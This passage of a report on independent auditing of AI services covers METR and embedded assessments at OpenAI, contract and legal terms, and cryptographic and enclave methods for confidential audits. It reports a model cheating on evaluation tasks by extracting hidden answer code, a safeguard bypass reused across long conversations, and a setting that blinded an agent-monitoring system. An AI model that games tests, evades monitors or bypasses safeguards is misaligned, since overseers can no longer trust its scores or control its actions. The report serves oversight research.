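| Protection from bans | Not listed |

METR also received updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post.

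The package suited METR's question, which was about capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considers neither figure robust. An evaluator without full records of the runs could easily have reported the higher number as a real ability.

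The same package would not suit an audit of ChatGPT, because METR's list doesn't include ChatGPT's system prompt, router or account checks. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, but warned that a later model might learn to avoid detection. According to METR, an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

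OpenAI's May 2026 playbook gives a developer's view of what a good evaluation needs. It separates three kinds of claim: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. Each requires a different scaffold, which OpenAI calls a "harness". A capability test should use the strongest realistic harness, a comparison should use the same one for every model, and a safeguard test should use whatever a serious attacker would build. In a test of GPT-5.5, AISI used Codex to build a custom harness that reused one method of bypassing the safeguards throughout long conversations. This worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

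In its playbook, OpenAI asks capability evaluators to include at least one baseline run in Codex, so that part of the test uses an interface customers have. It also wants reports to describe the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. This is good advice, but most of the duties fall on the evaluator. OpenAI offers guidance, further research, and reasoning text where an evaluator needs it. It doesn't promise filter logs, notice of changes or exemption from bans in the playbook, and it doesn't ask anyone there to report how the system routed requests.

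### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems and staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer to explain any refusal of a request.

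They mainly argue that some risks depend on internal arrangements that a developer can't easily reproduce for a remote evaluator. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Evaluators on site can also follow up surprises more quickly, and the developer doesn't have to send sensitive material over the internet.

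Evaluators working on site may overhear trade secrets, so the GovAI paper recommends supervised access, company-owned devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Few organisations are qualified to do the work. Even on-site access can be too limited. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, they could not query the model involved.

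Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, and evidence other than behaviour, because models increasingly recognise tests. It also argues for outside reviews of training runs, partly because a third party can examine sensitive records and publish only its conclusion. An outside group can also develop expertise in scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, and apply that expertise at several companies. Apollo acknowledges that the benefit depends on more than one developer taking part. It does this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the outcome.

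#### What OpenAI granted in November 2026

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
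| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Versions of the model from that run, with its training and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Models and systems, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

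Most of the details about Apollo, METR and Goodfire come from announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce agrees about its own part, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

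In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff.

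Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also points to a footnote where OpenAI says METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. The published terms clearly fall short of employee-like access, but they allow much longer work than the three weeks at Anthropic or the six days at OpenAI earlier in the year.

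#### What embedding adds to a test of the public endpoint

These four projects concern training, internal use and OpenAI's own tests, and none is mainly a test of the service that the public uses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a statement in which OpenAI similarly distinguishes investigations that need long on-site work with sensitive systems from those that mainly evaluate models that are deployed or soon will be.

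An embedded assessor could still help with an endpoint audit by reading the routing rules and filter settings instead of inferring them, and by checking whether the software in production matches what the developer evaluated. The assessor could also look up the server's records for requests that a colleague had sent from an anonymous account. If those requests went through a filter that the declared account's requests did not, that would explain the gap in refusal rates. This check should come last, because the provider would learn from it who owned the anonymous account.

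An auditor could get much of this access remotely if the provider sent the change log, the filter decisions and the routing label for each request. Working on site makes it harder for the provider to leave something out, since the auditor can compare the records with the running system. On-site access matters more for training runs, unreleased models and agents that work inside the company, which have no public endpoint to test.

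### Terms of service and safe harbours

Even an ordinary account can come with terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, as Abraham and Bucknall found for six of their nine providers. Of the six, only Cohere bans it explicitly, by forbidding use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think such terms could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

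A clause about competing products doesn't obviously apply to a nonprofit auditor, so the count of six is a cautious reading of the terms. However, in July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Most auditors, unlike OpenAI, are not direct competitors, but an auditor who depends on one account may not want to risk losing it.

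Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect good-faith testing for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Testers could still use anonymous accounts if they had to notify the provider afterwards, but not if they had to do so in advance. A ban on commercial purposes could exclude an audit firm that the pharmacy pays.

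Security researchers already have a form of the legal protection an auditor needs. A 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* promises not to sue over accidental, good-faith violations and waives any terms that would interfere with the research. Researchers may use only accounts they own, must stay within the listed systems and must keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorizes their release. The policy covers the search for security vulnerabilities, so an auditor who measures how often a pharmacy's AI assistant gives a wrong dose couldn't safely rely on it.

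### What the law reaches

Legal duties mostly concern models. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European Commission's guidance defines a substantial modification by a threshold for computing power, which suits further training but not a new prompt or filter.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess the provider's compliance with the Act when the documents it has requested don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article gives private auditors no right of access unless the Commission appoints them. It refers throughout to the model and doesn't mention system prompts, filters or routing. Requests through a public API would pass through all of these,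 so in practice the experts would be testing a served configuration, but the article doesn't expressly entitle them to know what it contains. The power to request source code could arguably cover the software that serves the model.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further for companies that sign it. Appendix 3.5, which the GovAI paper quotes, requires them to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that is. It may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The January paper by Charnock and colleagues matches each of these to a level of access:

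- **Best practice:** black-box access and minimal information, perhaps for a minor update.
- **State of the art:** some access to the model's internals and substantial information, for a large gain in capability.
- **More innovative:** white-box access and comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

This is their interpretation, and the Code doesn't require it. Appendix 3.5 concerns evaluations of the model. The Code addresses the served configuration most directly in Measure 7.1, the rule on reporting system prompts.

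Audits in Illinois will instead cover the developer's conduct. From 2028, the state's law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks. Under that section, each developer has to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. If a framework relies on a filter to prevent a catastrophe, the auditor could need to examine that filter as it runs. A wrong dose from the pharmacy's assistant would fall outside the law's concern with catastrophic risk.

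AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. It endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The new audits' coverage of the live system may depend on how developers describe their own duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses EU and Californian law, applies its risk assessments to "covered models" it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

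## Keeping the configuration and the tests confidential

Deeper access exposes more of each side's secrets. The pharmacy's system prompt may contain months of work on wording and the rules it uses to spot fraudulent orders. The auditor's test questions reach the provider's servers as soon as the test begins. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this as a mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs something the other wants to keep private.

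Companies want to protect their prompts and tool definitions from competitors and their filter rules from attackers, and to keep their users' conversations private. Some also prefer not to disclose which version is running. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could gain by showing evaluators one version and selling another, because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the most commercially useful. An arbitrary ID for each version would let the auditor detect a switch without learning anything else about the model.

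The auditor mainly wants to protect unpublished test questions. If the provider trains on them or tunes its filters to them, later results will show little beyond how well the system handles those questions. The scoring method needs protection for the same reason. Questions about subjects such as hacking may also be dangerous to publish. Bucknall and colleagues found that proposals for secure evaluations rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

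### What the contracts allow

Contracts currently provide most of this protection. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors who test models before release. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results.

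One excerpt defines confidential information broadly enough to include the assessor's own work product, the terms of the contract, and all output from models that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Each version or snapshot counts as a model, so an assessor who tested an early snapshot, or a version without safeguards, would still need permission to publish its output after the finished model went on sale.

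Another excerpt has looser terms. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and noncommercial research can include results from a generally available version. These terms suit an academic who audits a public endpoint. They might not cover a firm the pharmacy pays, and they would not let an auditor publish a secret prompt the company had shared.

These terms limit what readers can check. Anyone with an account can try to repeat a result from a public version, but not one from an unreleased snapshot. Readers also can't tell whether an assessor wrote something that OpenAI did not approve. The excerpts contain no deadline for OpenAI's decision, so a slow review could hold back a finding without anyone rejecting it.

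OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions, and that its conclusions and tone did not change as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still defends the review because it lets developers share technical details they would otherwise keep to themselves. Readers can give some weight to METR's word that OpenAI did not use its power over the conclusions, but the contract did not guarantee this.

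METR and Redwood Research worked under tighter terms when they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026. CNA reported in October 2026 that their researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public.

Using company devices makes leaks less likely, but it leaves the evaluators without their own copy of the evidence, which they might need if someone questions a finding. The redaction terms are a bigger problem for readers. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary can't tell how much is missing or whether it matters. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

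Apollo Research obtained better terms in November 2026 for its four months inside OpenAI. It will publish two reports. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement.

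The ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable may be hard to enforce, because evidence of a gap in a company's monitoring is unfavourable but also legitimately secret until someone fixes the gap. The right to explain what is missing is probably more useful, since Apollo can exercise it without proving why OpenAI asked for a redaction. Readers still can't check a conclusion whose evidence is missing, though.

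According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, so readers should at least learn about the larger gaps.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In a statement for an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that assessors have a process for getting statements from it about things they learn informally. This restriction on publishing protects the company from rumours, but an employee's accurate warning could remain unpublished if the conversation is the only evidence for it.

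### Keeping the test questions useful

A contract can also protect the auditor. OpenAI says it has given some assessors "zero-data retention where needed", which means it does not store their requests or the model's replies. The assessor can't check this from outside. Retention terms with the provider don't bind the pharmacy, whose server receives the same questions first and may keep its own logs.

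An auditor who doesn't want to rely on such a promise can hold back the most valuable questions. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a "semi-private" test set and a fully held-out one. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set, which Bucknall and colleagues attribute to the risk of sending questions through an API that the model's owner operates. Holding back questions keeps them confidential, but the auditor doesn't find out how the model would answer them.

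Even partial exposure can distort a result. Suppose a system would handle 70% of an auditor's 400 questions safely, but the provider has tuned its filters to 200 of them and now gets all of those right. The score becomes

$$\frac{200 + 0.7 \times 200}{400} = 85\%,$$

although the system is no safer on anything else.

The auditor can check whether the provider has adapted to the test questions by writing more questions than one test needs and dividing them at random. Suppose the first test uses 200, and a test of the next version uses the same 200 plus 200 new ones. The new version handles 90% of the old questions safely and 75% of the new ones. Because the division was random, both sets should be about equally hard, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 such comparisons. The provider has probably adapted to the old questions, by training or by changing a filter,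 so 75% is the better estimate of how often the system handles this kind of request safely. Each repeat of this method uses up 200 new questions, so the auditor has to keep writing them.

### Committing to a prompt in advance

The pharmacy may be willing to show its prompt to a regulator or another agreed reader, but not to the public. The public then needs some assurance that the pharmacy didn't edit the prompt before showing it. The pharmacy can provide this with a hash commitment, publishing a hash of the prompt before the test and revealing the text to the agreed reader afterwards.

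The plain hashes in an audit record do not fully protect confidentiality, because anyone who can guess a text can confirm the guess by hashing it. Suppose a competitor knows the standard template that the pharmacy used and lacks only the largest refund the assistant may offer, which is a whole number of dollars up to 500. The competitor can fill in each of the 500 amounts, hash the 500 versions and see which one matches the recorded hash.

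To prevent this, the pharmacy adds a long random value $r$ to the text before hashing it:

$$C = H(\text{configuration}, r).$$

If $r$ has 256 random bits, each of the 500 refund limits can be combined with $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) possible values of $r$, so the competitor can no longer search through every combination.

With invented values, the procedure works like this:

1. On November 2, before the test, the pharmacy chooses $r$ and computes $C$, which comes out as `4e81c7`. It publishes $C$ and keeps the prompt and $r$ secret.
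2. The auditor tests the assistant until November 6.
3. The pharmacy gives the prompt and $r$ to the agreed reader.
4. The reader computes the hash again. If the result is `4e81c7`, this is the text that the pharmacy committed to on November 2.

If the pharmacy had deleted an embarrassing sentence on November 5, the hash would not match, and with a modern hash function nobody can in practice find another text that matches. The auditor should accept only one commitment for each test, because otherwise the pharmacy could publish several and later reveal whichever looked best.

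The commitment proves that the text did not change, but not that the assistant ever used it. The pharmacy could commit to a harmless prompt and run a different one throughout the test. The reader could load the revealed prompt into the same model and compare its replies with the ones the auditor recorded, but small differences between prompts would be easy to miss.

The pharmacy can also commit to the prompt in parts, so it can reveal one instruction and keep the rest secret. Each part gets its own random value and hash, and $C$ is the hash of the list of hashes.

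| Part of the prompt | Hash | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and greeting | `a17c` | Withheld |
| Cheaper alternatives | `58fe` | Revealed, with its random value |
| Fraud checks | `d903` | Withheld |
| Delivery times | `26b1` | Withheld |

Anyone who receives the second part, its random value and the four hashes can compute `58fe`, then hash the list and get `4e81c7`. They learn that this instruction was in the committed prompt and that there are three other parts, but not whether any of those parts contains an exception to the instruction.

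An auditor can commit to test questions and a scoring rule in the same way. If the pharmacy suspects that the auditor published only the worst 50 of 500 results, an agreed reader can compare the published results with the full set of questions. This keeps the questions hidden from the public, but the provider can still see them because its endpoint receives them during the test.

### Linking the text to the running system

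Secure hardware can provide the link that a commitment lacks. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes using such hardware to protect the routers that pass requests between customers and model APIs, and explains how it works. An enclave is an isolated region of a processor whose contents even the machine's operating system can't read or change. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software inside it. The hardware then issues an attestation, a signed document that contains the measurement and that others can trace to the hardware's maker.

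Suppose the pharmacy and its provider ran the whole assistant inside an enclave. The auditor would proceed as follows:

1. The auditor examines the server software in advance and computes the measurement it should have. This software loads a model, a filter and a system prompt, and adds no other text.
2. The auditor sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The enclave returns an attestation with the measurement, the nonce, its own encryption key, and the commitment that it has computed from the prompt and random value it loaded.
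4. The auditor checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and confirms that the commitment is `4e81c7`.
5. The auditor encrypts the test questions so that only this enclave can read them.

The nonce prevents the pharmacy from replaying an old attestation. Including the encryption key ensures that the questions go to the enclave that produced the attestation. The auditor would then know, without reading the committed prompt, that it was loaded in the system that answered. If the software did not keep the questions, the provider would not see them either.

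If the measured software lets an operator insert another prompt after it starts, the attestation will be genuine but the conclusion drawn from it will be wrong. Someone therefore has to read the software's code, and the auditor's checking program must also be correct. The enclave also can't check whether a tool's output is true. For example, it can record that the order lookup returned "shipped", but not whether the parcel has left the warehouse.

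### A prototype for confidential audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version of part of this. Their system is for a provider that won't release its weights and an auditor who will share test questions only with a regulator.

The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions. The provider then sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, produces an overall score, and publishes an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave runs it only if its hash matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed record linking the model, the customer's message, the reply and the audit score.

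For the weights, this is close to the chain of custody that no provider offered when Abraham and Bucknall looked for one. It covers less of a commercial service, since the prototype serves a bare model without a router or business tools. The single score keeps anyone from using the test to smuggle out the provider's weights, but it also keeps the auditor from reading the failed answers to find out what went wrong.

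The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with the weights reduced to 4 bits to fit the available memory. The researchers compared the enclave with three ordinary set-ups, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic conversations.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
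|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times for the second comparison, but that figure compares the four ordinary cores with the graphics processor. Most of the extra cost came from running a language model on a general-purpose processor. At these speeds, a test with 30,000 replies of 300 tokens each would take one enclave about 57 days and cost $522, while the graphics processor would finish in about 12 hours for $11.

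Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about 5×, but they did not build this. At the time, such enclaves could not span several graphics processors, which ruled out the largest models.

The lower accuracy in the table also matters because the protocol lets a provider test a compressed model in place of the full one and prove that it came from the full one. That proof doesn't show that the two models behave the same way. The 16-bit version scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU, which the researchers attribute to precision and context length. Safety scores could also differ, in either direction.

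An auditor who uses this system no longer has to trust the provider's account of which model the auditor tested, but everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on enclaves, some of which exploit side channels, such as timing, that leak information about a computation. They suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose whose attestation to believe. This would make the result harder to fake, but it would also make the model and the questions easier to steal, because an attacker would only have to break one of the enclaves.

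#### Signed requests and sealed relays

Two other proposals from 2026 are less ambitious but could fit existing services more easily. *AEX* (2026) adds signed records to ordinary language model APIs. A trusted issuer, such as the provider, signs a commitment to the request together with a commitment to the complete reply. If a relay changes either one, a chain of signed records can show what it changed. An auditor could use such a record to prove that they had not made up a shocking reply. *AEX* states that its records do not prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt. A provider could sign accurate records for every reply while using an undisclosed prompt.

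Relays also put the auditor's questions at risk, because an ordinary relay can read everything that passes through it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that keeps this content away from the operator's business systems. The researchers tested this by putting a different marker in the prompt, the reply and the provider's login credential, then searching the data available to those systems. They found all three markers with an ordinary gateway and none with the protected one. The search covered only the connections they had built, so it doesn't rule out leaks elsewhere. The provider can still read the prompt when the protected gateway is used.

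### Proofs that don't rely on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware's maker. It lets someone verify that a statement about secret data is true without seeing the data. Here, the provider could prove that its reply is the output of the committed weights, given the committed prompt, the auditor's question and specified sampling settings. The auditor would check the proof against the published commitments. If the provider had used another prompt, it could not in practice produce a proof that passed.

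The proof is slow to make because it has to cover the enormous number of arithmetic operations behind every token. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. Their enclave would need almost two minutes for a 200-token reply, and even a hundredfold slowdown would increase that to about three hours. That might be acceptable for a few disputed replies, but not for a customer waiting for an answer about ibuprofen.

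Proofs about the prompt alone would take much less computation, because no model has to run. The pharmacy could, for example, prove that the committed text never mentions a certain drug company. This would not show that the prompt is fair to that company's products, since an instruction can favour a competitor without mentioning the company. Somebody still has to read the text to answer questions about its meaning.

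### Reporting on a secret prompt

An auditor can publish a useful finding about a secret prompt without publishing the prompt. Suppose the auditor has read the pharmacy's prompt and tested the assistant with and without the instruction about cheaper alternatives. With invented results, the finding might read:

> The system prompt that the pharmacy committed to for November 2–6, 2026 (commitment `4e81c7`) tells the assistant not to mention cheaper alternatives unless the customer asks about price. The assistant mentioned a cheaper alternative in 12 of 200 test conversations. A copy without this instruction did so in 148 of 200. The pharmacy asked the auditor to withhold the instruction's exact wording and the other three parts of the prompt, which cover tone, fraud checks and delivery times. The auditor has read all three, and none of them changes this finding.

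The commitment ties the finding to a specific text. If the pharmacy later denies that the instruction existed, a regulator can ask for the prompt and its random values and check them against the commitment. "Committed to" is deliberately narrower than "used", because without an attestation the auditor can't be certain that the assistant ran on this text. The two sets of conversations also support the finding, since readers can ask the public assistant about a medicine without mentioning price and see whether it behaves as described.

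A paraphrase can be disputed, because the real sentence might be milder or harsher than the auditor's description. The pharmacy could settle the dispute by revealing that one part of the prompt with its random value. If it refuses, a second person with permission to read the prompt could confirm that the description is fair.

It also helps to test one of the company's public claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing assessments of scheming to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. If the pharmacy advertises that its assistant "always tells you about cheaper options", the auditor can report that the claim is false and cite the 12 out of 200 as evidence, even if the contract forbids describing the prompt.

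Readers can learn from the last two sentences of the finding how much is missing and whether it matters. If the pharmacy had not let the auditor read the part on fraud checks, the auditor would have had to say so and could not have ruled out an exception there. Under terms like those METR and Redwood accepted, the auditor could not have disclosed on its own that anything was missing, so the contract has to include that right before the test begins.
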